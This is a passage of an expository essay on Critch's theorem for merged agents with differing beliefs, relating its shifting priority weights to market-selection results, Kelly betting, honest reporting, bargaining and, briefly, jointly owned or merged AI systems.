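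D(q, p) = Σₓ q(x) · ln(q(x) / p(x)).

The divergence D(q, p) is zero if p equals q and positive otherwise. When observations are independent, the logarithm of the ratio of member 1's weight to member 2's changes by an average of D(q, p₂) − D(q, p₁) per observation. Alice's divergence is zero and Bob's is 0.02.

| Mornings | Ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's if exactly 60% are icy | Chance that Bob is ahead |
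| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.2 | 37% |
| 100 | 7.5 | 18% |
| 500 | 23,600 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 560 million | Below 0.1% |

Bob is ahead after 100 mornings if at most 55 of them were icy, and that is not an unusual result. The drift grows in proportion to the number of observations, while random variation grows only with the square root of that number. At 100 mornings the two are about the same size. A merged agent that makes a few dozen decisions may therefore favour the worse forecaster throughout.

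Bob himself expects about 50 of the first 100 mornings to be icy, which would put him ahead by 7.7 to 1.

The average ratio is a poor guide to what usually happens. An icy morning multiplies the ratio of Bob's weight to Alice's by 0.833, and a clear one multiplies it by 1.25. Under the true probabilities, the average of these factors is exactly 1, so the average ratio over all possible histories stays the same. The ratio still nearly always falls in the long run, because the average is kept up by a few very rare histories in which Bob has an enormous lead. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, make a similar point about overconfident investors. They can earn higher expected returns by taking extra risks, but expected returns do not determine who still has money in the long run.

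Kullback–Leibler divergence also differs from ordinary distance, so a forecast can be closer to the true probability and still have a larger divergence. Suppose the true chance of ice is 90%, one member says 99% and another says 80%. The first forecast is slightly closer, but its divergence is 0.14, compared with 0.04 for the second. The first member gave a morning without ice only a 1% chance, so each one lowers that member's weight relative to the other's by more than nine icy mornings raise it. Overconfident members therefore lose weight quickly even when their best guess is nearly right.

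### Members who learn

Bob's weight collapses because he never changes his mind. He still gives ice a probability of 0.5 after 300 icy mornings out of 500. A more sensible member would have a prior that allowed for learning.

Suppose Carol starts by thinking that every long-run frequency of ice between 0% and 100% is equally likely, and updates each morning. After 100 mornings with 60 icy ones, Alice's weight is 8.2 times Carol's, so Carol has done slightly worse than Bob. But after 500 mornings, Alice's weight is only 18 times Carol's. By then Carol's forecasts are almost as good as Alice's, so she loses very little more weight relative to Alice. She doesn't regain the weight she lost early on, because the priority weight depends on the whole record of forecasts and not just on current skill.

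Blume and Easley (2006) proved similar results for traders in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*. Other things being equal, wealth moves towards traders who use Bayes' rule and whose priors include the truth, and among those traders it moves towards the ones with fewer unknowns to learn. Carol has one number to learn, while Alice has none. A member who started out uncertain about many things would do worse than Carol, even if that uncertainty was reasonable at the time.

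If two members are estimating the same unknown number and neither has ruled out its true value, the ratio of their weights approaches a constant. For example, if Dan's prior is proportional to the frequency of ice, his weight settles at about 1.2 times Carol's. The extreme shifts in the table therefore require a disagreement that no amount of evidence resolves.

### Syndicates and markets

Economists found the same weights much earlier, in models of how people divide risky income. Suppose the robot earns a fixed amount each day and divides it between its owners. To maximise the sum of their utilities, each multiplied by a priority weight, it must choose a division for which

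wᵢ · Pᵢ(history) · uᵢ′(cᵢ)

is the same for both owners. Here cᵢ is the amount that owner i receives and uᵢ′(cᵢ) is how much utility a little more would add. If the expression were higher for Alice, the robot could raise the total by moving some money from Bob to her.

In 1968 the economist Robert Wilson studied *syndicates*, groups that make a joint decision under uncertainty and share the proceeds. When members disagreed about the probabilities, an efficient contract gave each member more in the states that member thought more likely than the others did. In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley (2006) give the condition for efficiency over an infinite sequence of dates. It includes each trader's starting weight, the probability their beliefs gave to the history so far, and their discount factor, which measures how much they care about later dates.

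The condition determines how the priority weights divide the earnings. If both owners' utilities are logarithms of what they receive, their shares are proportional to their weights, so Alice gets 88% of the earnings when her weight is 7.5 times Bob's. If the owners are more averse to risk, with u′(c) = 1/c³, the ratio of their shares is the cube root of the ratio of their weights. Alice then gets only 66% at the same weights. Bob's share keeps falling, but more slowly, and is still 3% after 500 mornings.

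A market can produce the same division without a robot. If markets are *complete*, meaning that people can trade contracts on every possible history, then every competitive equilibrium is Pareto optimal. The condition then holds for some set of starting weights, which depend on what the traders owned at the start. The result about priority weights therefore also applies to which traders become rich.

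*Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni 2000) showed that among traders who have the same discount factor and choose how much to save, those who predict accurately drive out the rest. Blume and Easley had found earlier that this can fail if everyone follows a fixed savings rule. They later extended Sandroni's result to any Pareto-optimal allocation in an economy whose total output stays within bounds, where attitudes to risk do not affect who survives.

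This happens because, over an endless sequence of mornings, Alice is certain that 60% will be icy and Bob is certain that 50% will. Each considers the other's future impossible, so each will give up everything in it for a little more in their own. Since the road is icy on 60% of mornings, Bob has given up everything in the future that actually happens.

The same analysis shows that a poor forecaster can outlast a better one by being more patient. Blume and Easley give each trader a *survival index*, the logarithm of the discount factor minus the divergence of the trader's beliefs from the truth. Any trader whose index is below the highest eventually loses everything. Suppose Bob's discount factor is 0.96 and Alice's is 0.94. Relative to Alice's index, Bob's is raised 0.021 by his patience and lowered 0.020 by his worse forecasts, so Alice eventually loses everything.

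Discount factors are part of members' utility functions, so patience affects a merged agent's actions but not its priority weights. If Alice is less patient than Bob, a Pareto-optimal policy gives her more of the early benefits and him more of the later ones. An observer who looked only at who benefits after many years might therefore mistake Bob for the better forecaster.

### What was new in 2017

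In their interview, Filan asked Critch why nobody had proved his theorem before 2017. Critch suggested that researchers who studied disagreement had mostly looked at a single moment, while those who studied sequences of decisions had mostly ignored differences in belief.

This seems fair about computer science, but economists had been combining the two for years. Blume and Easley's draft of *The Market Organism* dates its first version to November 2000. The draft already maximises a weighted sum of members' utilities, each calculated with that member's own beliefs, and derives the likelihood ratio from it. Critch and Russell discuss related work from social choice, bargaining and multi-agent planning, but not these papers on markets.

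Their theorem still covers cases that the market models leave out. In those models, nobody's actions affect whether the road is icy, and the only decision is how to divide a single good. Critch's agent can change the world and choose what to observe. Its members can also care about entire sequences of events instead of adding up utility day by day. So although the formula for the weights is old, applying it to an agent that acts seems to be new.

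### Bettors and prediction markets

The link between weight and wealth is easiest to see in gambling. The *Kelly rule*, which John Kelly published in 1956, maximises the expected growth rate of a gambler's wealth over repeated bets. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if the road is icy, another pays $1 if it is clear, and their prices add to $1. A Kelly bettor then spends a share of their wealth on each ticket equal to the probability they assign to it paying out.

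If Alice and Bob start with $100 each, she spends $60 on ice and he spends $50. Together they put $110 of their $200 on ice, so the ticket costs $0.55. If the road is icy, Alice ends with $109 and Bob with $91, a ratio of 1.2. If it is clear, she ends with $89 and he ends with $111, a ratio of 0.8. The robot multiplied the ratio of Alice's priority weight to Bob's by these same factors.

The price of the ticket is a linear pool of the bettors' beliefs, with their shares of the wealth as belief weights. Those shares change by Bayes' rule. Blume and Easley derive the same prices for investors with logarithmic utility and conclude that market prices change as the beliefs of a Bayesian who began with one hypothesis per trader would.

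In 2012, Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock compared the predictions of a market of Kelly bettors with those of its best bettor. The market's probability for a whole sequence of events is the average of the bettors' probabilities, weighted by starting wealth, so it is at least the best bettor's probability times that bettor's starting share of the wealth. If 1,000 bettors start with equal wealth, the market's total error, measured by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, exceeds the best bettor's by at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9. This limit holds for any number of events, whether or not the events have true probabilities.

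The guarantee is relative to the market's best trader, so the market can still forecast badly if that trader does. The guarantee also doesn't prove that real prediction markets are accurate because wealth shifts between traders. Blume and Easley point out that traders in the Iowa Electronic Markets, where people bet on elections, may do well because they learn from prices. In that case the forecasts could improve before much money changed hands.

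### When every model is wrong

If no member's model is true, the weights move towards the member whose model diverges least from the truth. That can be worse than keeping a mixture. Suppose the road is icy on 52% of mornings, one member always says 60% and another always says 40%. Their average, 50%, is nearly right. But the logarithm of the ratio of their weights moves by an average of 0.016 per morning in favour of the first member. A linear pool updated by Bayes' rule therefore moves from 50% towards 60%, which is further from the truth.

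QuantEcon's *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets*, an online lecture, simulates a more extreme case. One trader thinks that a quantity is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the other expects high values. In each period a fair coin picks which trader's model generates the quantity, so an equal average of the two models would be exactly right. After 100 periods, the first trader consumed 92% of the output on average over 10,000 simulations, because the second trader had given a very small probability to low values, which were fairly common whenever the coin picked the first trader's model.

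If two members are equally wrong, the ratio of their weights never settles. When the true chance of ice is 50% and the members say 60% and 40%, each morning multiplies or divides the ratio by 1.5. After 100 mornings, there is a 62% chance that one of them leads by more than 10 to 1, although neither is the better forecaster. In a market with complete trading, each of two such traders would at times own almost everything. Blume and Easley find that, with more than three possible outcomes, a trader whose beliefs lie between those of others can disappear despite having a survival index as high as theirs.

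*The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* describes this as a conflict between selecting the best forecaster and letting opposite errors cancel out, and shows that markets can keep the benefit of averaging if some traders base their beliefs partly on the market's consensus. Suppose the members who say 60% and 40% each move halfway towards the market price. When the first owns nearly everything, the price is close to 60%. The second then forecasts about 50%, which is correct, and starts to win money back. Neither can take over, so the price stays around the true probability.

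Kelly bettors who stake only part of their wealth behave this way. Holding a dollar in cash has the same result as spending it on both tickets in proportion to their prices, as someone who believed the market would do. Bettors who hold back cash are therefore, in effect, partly deferring to the other bettors.

Even the model with the smallest divergence may be a bad guide to the decision that matters. Suppose Alice and Bob own a warehouse by a river and are deciding whether to build a flood wall.

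| | Dry day | Wet day | Flood | Divergence from the truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truth | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0 |
| Alice | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0.014 |
| Bob | 65% | 34% | 1% | 0.048 |

Bob is right about floods, and Alice thinks they are ten times rarer than they are. But Alice is much better at predicting ordinary rain, so her weight is typically 29 times Bob's after 100 days. If they have the same interests, the merged agent comes to rely on her flood forecast and may decide not to build the wall.

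### Incomplete markets

The results about traders also depend on complete markets. Blume and Easley show how accurate traders can lose when people cannot trade on some events. If some investors are too optimistic about an asset and bid up its price, investors with correct beliefs may find it best to save less and consume more now. The optimists save more and end up with the wealth.

Coury and Sciubba (2012), in *Belief heterogeneity and survival in incomplete markets*, find that a range of beliefs can survive in incomplete markets whatever the traders' discount factors are, and that some of these beliefs never approach the truth. *Wealth Dynamics and Asset Prices* reports numerical examples by other economists in which less informed traders come to dominate. These results don't show that completing the market would be an improvement. Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015), in *A Case for Incomplete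 Markets*, propose a criterion for comparing market structures when beliefs differ.

These cases don't contradict the theorem about merged agents, because it applies to Pareto optimal policies and an equilibrium in an incomplete market need not be Pareto optimal. But they affect what we should expect of real institutions. Two firms that run a joint venture through a series of separate deals, and keep their own savings, are more like traders in an incomplete market than owners of a single optimal policy. Each firm's influence may then depend on how much it reinvests rather than how well it predicts.

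### What accuracy doesn't cover

Even with a Pareto-optimal policy, only what the agent observes affects the weights. The robot that never learned whether cake harmed its owners' health could not give more weight to the owner who was right about it. Members who choose the robot's sensors therefore help to decide whose knowledge will count. The events it observes most often also affect the weights most, whether or not they are important. Suppose that, after 500 mornings of ice forecasts, Alice is 90% sure that a bridge is safe and Bob is 90% sure that it isn't. When the bridge collapses, Bob's weight relative to Alice's is multiplied by 9, but she still leads by about 2,600 to 1. The size of this change depends on the probability each of them gave to the collapse, not on how much damage it did.

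Predicting well is also no evidence of good values. If Alice wants the robot to harass the neighbours, her skill at forecasting ice still gives that aim more weight.

Observations are also slow to offset a difference in bargaining power. If Bob starts with 100 times Alice's weight, her weight typically takes 229 mornings to match his. A venture whose main decisions come in its first month may end before her accuracy has much effect. In Critch's theorem, the agent runs for a fixed number of steps, so it may not run long enough for predictive accuracy to outweigh the initial weights.

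Critch notes that the theorem does not account for what each member could get if negotiations failed. A strong outside option can affect the weights only through the bargaining that sets them. In markets, a trader's starting weight can also depend on other traders' beliefs. In QuantEcon's example, the second trader expects the first trader's future income to be high and so bids up the price of claims on it. The first trader therefore begins with 59% of the wealth, despite expecting to earn only half of the total income on average.

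### When a small weight is enough

A low weight does Bob little harm if he and Alice want the same things. The robot pursues the same goal whatever their weights are, so Bob loses only influence over its forecasts. If he is the worse forecaster, losing that influence usually makes him better off.

A small weight is also enough when nobody else cares about the outcome. If only Bob cares what colour the robot is, it will be the colour he wants, because any positive weight breaks a tie. But the others must be almost indifferent. After 500 mornings, the robot would not repaint itself if Alice lost even 1/20,000 as much utility as Bob gained.

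If members' interests conflict and they don't want forecast accuracy to affect whose interests count, they can fix the utility weights and combine only their beliefs. The table compares three methods, each starting from equal weights, after 100 mornings, 60 of them icy.

| Method | Ratio of Alice's utility weight to Bob's | Probability of ice used for the next morning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pareto-optimal policy | 7.5 | 0.6 for Alice's interests and 0.5 for Bob's |
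| Fixed utility weights, one linear pool updated by Bayes' rule | 1 | 0.59 |
| Fixed utility weights, equal linear or geometric pool of current forecasts | 1 | 0.55 |

With the second method, the robot learns that Alice is the better forecaster but still treats the owners' interests equally. With the third, it doesn't learn whose forecasts are better.

Both alternatives give up something that Alice and Bob would each have chosen at the start. If their utilities are logarithmic and the robot divides its earnings after checking the road, shifting the weights on the first morning is worth about as much to each of them as a 0.5% rise in that day's earnings. Bob would accept this expected gain every day, even though the same rule leaves him with less than 0.01% of the earnings after 500 typical mornings.

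## Fairness, honest reporting and the choice of starting weights

Bob agreed to the rule that left him with less than 0.01% of the robot's earnings, and he would probably resent it long before the 500th morning. A group considering such a rule must decide whether to hold members to bets they lose, how to get honest reports of their beliefs, what starting weights to use, and what members should tell one another before they sign.

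### Holding members to their bets

In his interview with Filan, Critch called his theorem partly a negative result, because it exposes a conflict between cooperation and fairness. A policy that exploits differences in belief is easier to agree on, but it is unfair to members whose beliefs turn out to be wrong. Critch thinks a good method would balance the two aims, but he has no formula for doing so.

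Critch used the interview itself as an example. Suppose he cares about privacy and assumes that the recording software is safe, while Filan knows that the company behind it is careless with data. By agreeing to record the conversation, Critch unknowingly bets that the software is safe. He later learns that he has lost the bet, because someone has downloaded the audio, including his neighbour's voice in the background.

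Filan replied that people already live with institutions that reward better information, such as the stock market. Critch answered that many people object to the stock market, and mentioned the Occupy Wall Street protests. Filan also pointed out that investors who know little about individual companies can protect themselves by investing in the whole market. Similarly, a member of a merged agent can report the average of everyone's forecasts, weighted by the members' current weights, and its share of the total weight will then stay the same whatever happens.

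One reviewer of the paper by Desai and colleagues doubted that people would accept the rule. The reviewer thought that people often prefer a fair arrangement to a Pareto-optimal one that is unfair to them.

Whether the cake bet is unfair depends partly on when we measure welfare. It is equal *ex ante*, before the colour is known, but *ex post* one member gets 30 and the other gets 0. The economists Ross Starr and Peter Hammond analysed the conflict between these two standards in the 1970s and 1980s.

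A planner who uses the ex post standard judges how utility is distributed in each state, and then weights the states by their probability. One way to favour equality is to add up the square roots of members' utilities. But Marc Fleurbaey notes in *Assessing risky social situations* that methods like this add risk aversion even where there is no inequality. Suppose a gamble gives everyone a utility of 100 or everyone a utility of 0, with equal probability. All members prefer the gamble to a certain 40 each, but the planner would choose the certain 40, because its average square root is 6.3 and the gamble's is 5.

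Fleurbaey's alternative uses the *equally distributed equivalent*, the level of utility that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. When everyone gets the same amount, the equivalent is that amount, so the planner takes the gamble. If we calculate it with square roots, the equivalent of 30 for one member and 0 for the other is 7.5. A split cake gives 20, so this planner rejects the cake bet whatever the chance of red.

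The ex ante standard has its own difficulty. If members should have equal prospects, tossing a coin is a fair way to award a prize. But once Bob has lost the toss, his prospects are worse than Alice's, so the standard seems to require another toss. Fleurbaey attributes this objection to Roger Myerson, John Broome and Hammond, and a reply to Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal, who argue that a decision can take account of the past, including the chance Bob has already had. A policy that keeps its starting weights takes account of the past in this way, but Bob may still ask for another toss.

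Suppose Bob can insist on half the cake whenever he loses. Alice then gets half of a red cake and none of a green one, so she expects 0.9 × 20 = 18, less than she would expect if they split every cake. Bob expects 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 30 = 29. If Alice can also insist on half when she loses, they split every cake and the bet has no effect.

So members gain from betting only if they can enforce the result. Each could leave a deposit worth at least 20, the amount a loser would gain by refusing to pay. They could also limit losses in advance. Suppose the robot divides money instead of cake, and each member's utility is the logarithm of their share. With equal starting weights and the 90–10 disagreement, the winner gets 90% of the money. Guaranteeing each member at least 20% would double the loser's share and preserve 90% of the gain each member expects from betting.

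The argument from consent supports enforcing the cake bet in full, just as it supported letting the duellists fight. An even split may not have been a realistic alternative anyway. If each member could get a utility of 22 alone, neither would agree to share for 20, so a group that ruled out bets would have no deal. Consent counts for less when the loser lacked information that the other party had. Critch says that if he had known about the software in his example, he might have declined the interview, and that this might have been the right outcome.

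### Whether honesty pays

The cake example shows that the rule does not prevent cheating, contrary to what another reviewer of the paper by Desai and colleagues suggested. The reviewer's reason was that members gain weight by supplying a model that explains the observations well.

Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, but suppose she reports 50%. With equal starting weights, if the cake is red, her priority weight is 0.25 and Bob's is 0.05, so she still gets all of it. If the cake is green, her weight is 0.25 and Bob's is 0.45. Her weight is now more than half of his, so they split the cake. By her true beliefs she expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, instead of the 27 she would expect if she reported honestly. Bob's expectation falls from 27 to 18. The resulting policy is the same as if Alice had the right to demand half the cake whenever she lost.

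Bob can lie in the same way. The table shows what Alice and Bob expect, in that order, by their true beliefs.

| | Bob is honest | Bob reports 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice is honest | 27 and 27 | 18 and 29 |
| Alice reports 50% | 29 and 18 | 20 and 20 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each member does better by lying, whatever the other does. But if both lie, the robot sees no disagreement and splits every cake.

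An honest report maximises the expected logarithm of a member's own priority weight, so the reviewer's idea would be correct if members wanted to maximise that. But Alice wants cake, and her report divides a total probability of 1 between red and green. She needs to put only a little over 20% on red to win the whole red cake, and she can put the rest on green to get half of a green one.

Members are still tempted to misreport their beliefs, though less strongly, when the robot can divide the benefits finely. Suppose again that the robot divides money and utilities are logarithmic. If Bob honestly reports a 10% chance of red, Alice does best to report 63%. If there are 99 members like Bob, each with the same starting weight as Alice, her best report is 89%. In a large group, one member's report hardly changes the total weight, so a member gains little by distorting it.

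*Scoring rules* reward accurate forecasts directly. For example, Alice could receive a penalty equal to some stake times the square of her error, where the correct answer is 1 if the cake is red and 0 if it is green. Her expected penalty is lowest if she reports her true belief. The smallest lie that gains her 2 units is to report just under 55%, which raises her expected penalty by 0.35² ≈ 0.12 times the stake. To deter this lie, the stake must be above 16, which is more than half of what a whole cake is worth to her. The group also can't score forecasts about things it never observes.

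*Mechanism design*, the branch of economics that constructs rules for people who may lie, offers another remedy if members can pay in money and value it in proportion to its amount. Under a method developed by William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, each member pays for the loss that their report imposes on the others. If Alice weren't there, Bob would get every cake and expect 30. When both are honest, he expects 27, so she pays 3 and is left with 24. If she reports 50%, he expects 18, so she pays 12 and is left with 17. She therefore does best by reporting her beliefs honestly, and she also gains nothing by lying about her utilities. The payments have to go to an outsider, because otherwise Bob could gain by exaggerating his loss. Even after the payments, both members expect 24, which is better than splitting the cake.

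Without payments, *strategyproof* rules, under which nobody can ever gain by misreporting their beliefs or utilities, are much more limited. Sprumont (2016), in *Strategy-proof choice of acts*, shows that if a strategyproof rule for two members always chooses a Pareto-efficient outcome in each state, it must pick the favourite outcome of one member or the other in every state. *Strategyproof Choice of Acts*, a later paper, extends the result to larger groups. Bahel and Sprumont (2020), in *Strategyproof Choice of Social Acts*, replace efficiency with the requirement that the rule pick an act that everyone finds best, if there is one.

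For example, Alice could choose a colour and get the whole cake if it is that colour, with Bob getting it otherwise. She has no reason to lie about which colour she thinks is more likely. With the original beliefs, both expect 27. But if both thought red and green equally likely, each would expect only 15, compared with 20 from splitting the cake. The theorems cover rules that have to work for any preferences. If everyone knows that Alice and Bob care only about getting cake, a rule that ignores their reports and always splits it is also strategyproof.

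### Setting the starting weights

A group also needs a way to choose the starting weights. Harsanyi's theorem allows each weight to depend on everyone's preferences in any way. Sprumont quotes the economists Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens, who complain that this makes the formula "basically meaningless".

*Bargaining theory* derives the weights from what members could get without a deal. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) reviews it for agents who can't communicate and must guess which compromise the others will choose. The *Nash bargaining solution* maximises the product of the members' gains over their fallbacks. The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* gives each member the same fraction of the largest gain they could make. Neither result changes if a member multiplies all their utilities by ten. Since each gain is a difference in expected utility, each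 member's gain can be calculated using that member's own beliefs.

*Relative utilitarianism* rescales each member's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and adds them with equal weights. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) showed that it is the only method of combining preferences over lotteries that satisfies weakened versions of Kenneth Arrow's axioms for social choice. Arrow required a group's ranking of two options to depend only on how its members rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens relaxed this requirement because we can't tell how strongly someone prefers one option to another without comparing both with other options.

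A group can extend relative utilitarianism to members with different beliefs in two ways. It can calculate each member's scaled expected utility with that member's own beliefs, which gives the objective W with equal weights. Or it can average the members' beliefs equally and add their scaled utilities separately, as *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) does.

Brandl's main axiom applies when a group is indifferent between acts f and g, and a member who was indifferent between all acts comes to prefer f to g. The group must then prefer f too, provided the member's new belief gives each act's outcomes the same probabilities as the group's old belief did. This condition excludes spurious agreement. A second axiom prevents the group's ranking from depending on redundant acts, which are those that every member finds as good as some other act under consideration. For groups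 of at least three, Brandl's rule is the only one that satisfies these two axioms and four milder ones, including equal treatment of members.

These methods can give very different results. Suppose Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, but Bob thinks red and green are equally likely.

| Method | If the cake is red | If it is green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights, own beliefs | Split | All to Bob | 18 | 25 |
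| Nash, both fallbacks 0 | 25% chance that Alice gets it all, otherwise split | All to Bob | 20.3 | 22.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky, both fallbacks 0 | 37% chance that Alice gets it all, otherwise split | All to Bob | 21.3 | 21.3 |
| Nash, Alice's fallback 19 and Bob's 0 | All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 15 |
| Average beliefs (Brandl) | Split | Split | 20 | 20 |

Equal starting weights favour Bob here, because Alice puts so little probability on green that she loses nearly all her weight if the cake is green. If she could get 19 without Bob, she would refuse this deal, which gives her 18.

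Treutlein makes the same objection to scaling utilities in general. In one example, the first of two players can take an action that lowers her own utility by 1 and raises the second player's by 3, while the second has nothing to offer in return. If we scale both players' utilities to have the same variance, a measure of how much they vary between outcomes, and then maximize their sum, the first player should take the action, even though she would be better off with no deal. Scaling the utilities from 0 to 1 has the same result.

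*Fair Utilitarianism* notes that economists have criticised the 0–1 scale almost as often as they have used it. The scale gives someone who barely cares about a decision as much influence as someone whose livelihood depends on it. It can also depend on outcomes that a member considers impossible. Suppose the outcomes include a poisoned cake, worth −30 to Bob. His utilities now range over 60 units instead of 30, so the difference between a whole cake and no cake shrinks to half of his scale. This halves his influence over who gets ordinary cakes, even if he is certain that no cake is poisoned.

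The Nash solution avoids this problem but favors members with a good fallback. In the table, raising Alice's fallback from 0 to 19 reduces Bob's expected utility by a third. Alice's fallback also depends on her beliefs, so she gains from being overconfident about what she could get alone. Treutlein also notes that parties may choose threats to improve their bargaining position. Sprumont's product of expected utilities does not depend on fallbacks, and in the table it matches the Nash solution when both fallbacks are 0.

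In groups of three or more, some members may also do better by leaving together. Treutlein shows that the Nash solution can give a subgroup less than its members could get on their own, so the subgroup may leave even if the weights suit each member individually.

### Sharing information first

Before they bet or bargain, members should find out why they disagree. By Aumann's theorem, people with the same prior cannot disagree about the probability of a hypothesis if their probabilities are common knowledge. To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that Alice gives a hypothesis H probability a and Bob gives it probability b. Then there is some event E, also common knowledge, that includes only situations in which Alice's private evidence would lead her to a and Bob's would lead him to b. Averaging over those situations shows that, conditional on E, Alice's prior gives H probability a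 and Bob's gives it probability b. If they have the same prior, a and b must be equal.

The proof fails if the priors differ, because the two averages then come from different distributions. Critch told Filan that if the theorem required a score of 1 on some measure of agreement, real people might reach 0.3.

Filan also mentioned the economist Robin Hanson's argument that rational people with different priors must disagree about where those priors came from. If Bob is an optimist only because of his genes, and he admits that those genes have nothing to do with the colour of the cake, his optimism gives him no reason to expect the cake to be green.

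Differences in evidence should be treated differently from differences in priors. Suppose Alice and Bob both start with a 50% probability of red, and Alice then sees something through the box that raises hers to 90%. If Bob knows this and trusts her, he should move to 90% too, and they then have no reason to bet. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved in 1982 that, under conditions like Aumann's, new private information alone never leads people to trade, because each party's willingness to trade reveals what they know.

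If Bob mistakes Alice's evidence for a hunch and keeps his probability of red at 50%, he can lose heavily. Suppose the robot divides money, utilities are logarithmic and the starting weights are equal. Alice then gets 64% of the money if the cake is red and 17% if it is green, which is worth as much to her as a guaranteed 56%. If the correct probability of red is 90%, Bob's prospects are worth only as much as a guaranteed 39%.

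Alice therefore has a reason to keep quiet about what she saw. But she and Bob could both gain from the trade of information for weight that Critch and Russell suggest. If Bob offers Alice a starting weight of 0.57 in return for her evidence, they will agree about the colour afterwards, so she gets 57% for certain and he gets 43%. Both are better off than if she had kept the secret. However, Bob can't tell what the evidence is worth until he hears it, and by then he has no reason to give her the extra weight.

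When the members disagree because their priors differ, they have no evidence to exchange. They must then choose between betting on their disagreement and pooling their beliefs.

### An expert committee

Suppose three experts divide a research budget of €9 million among their fields. Before they pay out the money, they will learn whether a vaccine trial has succeeded, although the result won't change what any field needs. Mira gives success a probability of 80%, Lena 60% and Oskar 40%. Each expert's utility is the logarithm of their own field's budget. A Pareto-optimal policy with equal starting weights divides the money as follows.

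| | Mira's field | Lena's field | Oskar's field |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The trial succeeds | €4 million | €3 million | €2 million |
| The trial fails | €1.5 million | €3 million | €4.5 million |

Mira values the policy as much as a 10% budget increase over €3 million each, and Oskar values it as much as an 8% increase. Lena's forecast equals the average, so she neither gains nor loses.

The committee should first ask where the forecasts come from. Suppose all three members would say 60% on the published evidence, and Mira and Oskar have each seen separate, independent data. Mira's data raise the odds of success from 1.5 to 4 (80%), and Oskar's lower them from 1.5 to 0.67 (40%). Someone who had seen both sets of data would have odds of 1.5 × (4/1.5) × (0.67/1.5) = 1.78, or a probability of 64%. After a full discussion all three should give this number, and each field then gets €3 million.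 If the forecasts are still 80%, 60% and 40% after the discussion, the members have different priors, and a linear pool gives 60%.

Even then, the committee has little reason to bet. If the trial succeeds, researchers and patients in Oskar's field lose €1 million, and they never agreed to the risk. The bet isn't needed to keep the committee together either, if the ministry that funds it would otherwise divide the money equally.

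Betting would also distort the forecasts. If the others are honest, Mira does best to report 74% instead of 80%, and Oskar 48% instead of 40%, so the committee would hear less disagreement than there is. Fixing the budgets removes this motive to moderate forecasts but can create a motive to exaggerate them. Suppose the committee will pay for a follow-up trial only if the average forecast is at least 65%. Mira wants the follow-up, so she reports 96%, which raises the average from 60% to just over 65%. The committee could instead use the median forecast, which would stay at 60%, or, if the members care about their reputations, publish everyone's squared errors over many trials.

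The starting weights still have to be chosen. Suppose that if the committee fails to agree, a company will give Mira's field €2 million and the other two fields will get nothing. A Nash bargain that measures gains in euros then gives her field €4.3 million and the other two €2.3 million each. Business partners might accept this split, since each brings their own alternatives to the deal. But a ministry that doesn't want public money to go to the field with the richest sponsor would have to set the weights itself.

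## Merged and jointly owned AI systems

A ministry can set a committee's weights because it provides the money. Two governments considering a joint AI system have no such body above them to set the weights, and either can leave and build its own system. Two AI systems with different goals could one day face a similar choice, if they were able to hand everything they control to a common successor. These are separate problems, because owners who share a system remain after it starts work, while AI systems that merge are replaced by their successor.

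### Sharing a system instead of racing

Critch wrote his 2017 paper with an arms race in mind. If two nations can't agree on the policy of a shared AI system, each may build its own, and the competition leaves both with less time to make their systems safe. Critch and Russell argue that each owner will find sharing more attractive if the system's policy takes account of the owners' different beliefs. They expect the same to hold for smaller products, such as an office assistant that a team controls or a security system that several companies share.

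Suppose two nations each value full control of the technology at 100, no control at 0, and a partial share at its percentage. Both think a race has a 20% chance of ending in a disaster that leaves them with 0. Otherwise the nation with the better design wins, and each is 70% sure that its own design is better. A joint system could test both designs before dividing control.

| Arrangement | What each nation expects | Expected total, whoever has the better design |
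| --- | --- | --- |
| Race | 56 | 80 |
| Share control equally | 50 | 100 |
| Share a system that gives full control to the nation with the better design | 70 | 100 |
| Share a system that gives that nation 66% and the other 34% | 56.4 | 100 |

Both nations would rather race than share equally, even though the race destroys a fifth of the expected value. They would prefer a joint system that settles their bet to either option. Their shared preference for this system over equal sharing is a case of spurious unanimity, but their preference for it over the race is not, because if they agreed about whose design was likely to be better, each would still expect 25% more from the joint system than from the race.

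The nations also don't have to stake all of their control on the bet. The 66–34 division is enough to prevent the race, and it leaves the loser with a third of the control. It isn't Pareto optimal by the nations' own beliefs, since both would like a larger bet. But a designer who worries that bets are unfair could look for the smallest one that keeps both parties in the agreement.

All this assumes that the nations haven't made a deal because they disagree about its terms. If each mainly fears that the other will break the deal, a better policy won't help much. In his interview with Filan, Critch mentioned the discouraging precedent of Cold War game theorists, including Robert Aumann and Thomas Schelling, who tried to devise protocols for nuclear disarmament and, by his account, admitted that they had failed. He also said that by 2020 his own theorem had attracted only isolated interest.

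### Merging into a successor

In *trade or merge?*, a mailing-list message, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) compared cooperation between AI systems with cooperation between companies. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Companies that merge avoid some of these problems, but they must then keep managers and employees working in the owners' interests. AI systems might avoid this problem too by building a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, checking its design during construction, and transferring all their information and assets to it. Dai thought this might lead any society of AIs to merge voluntarily into one.

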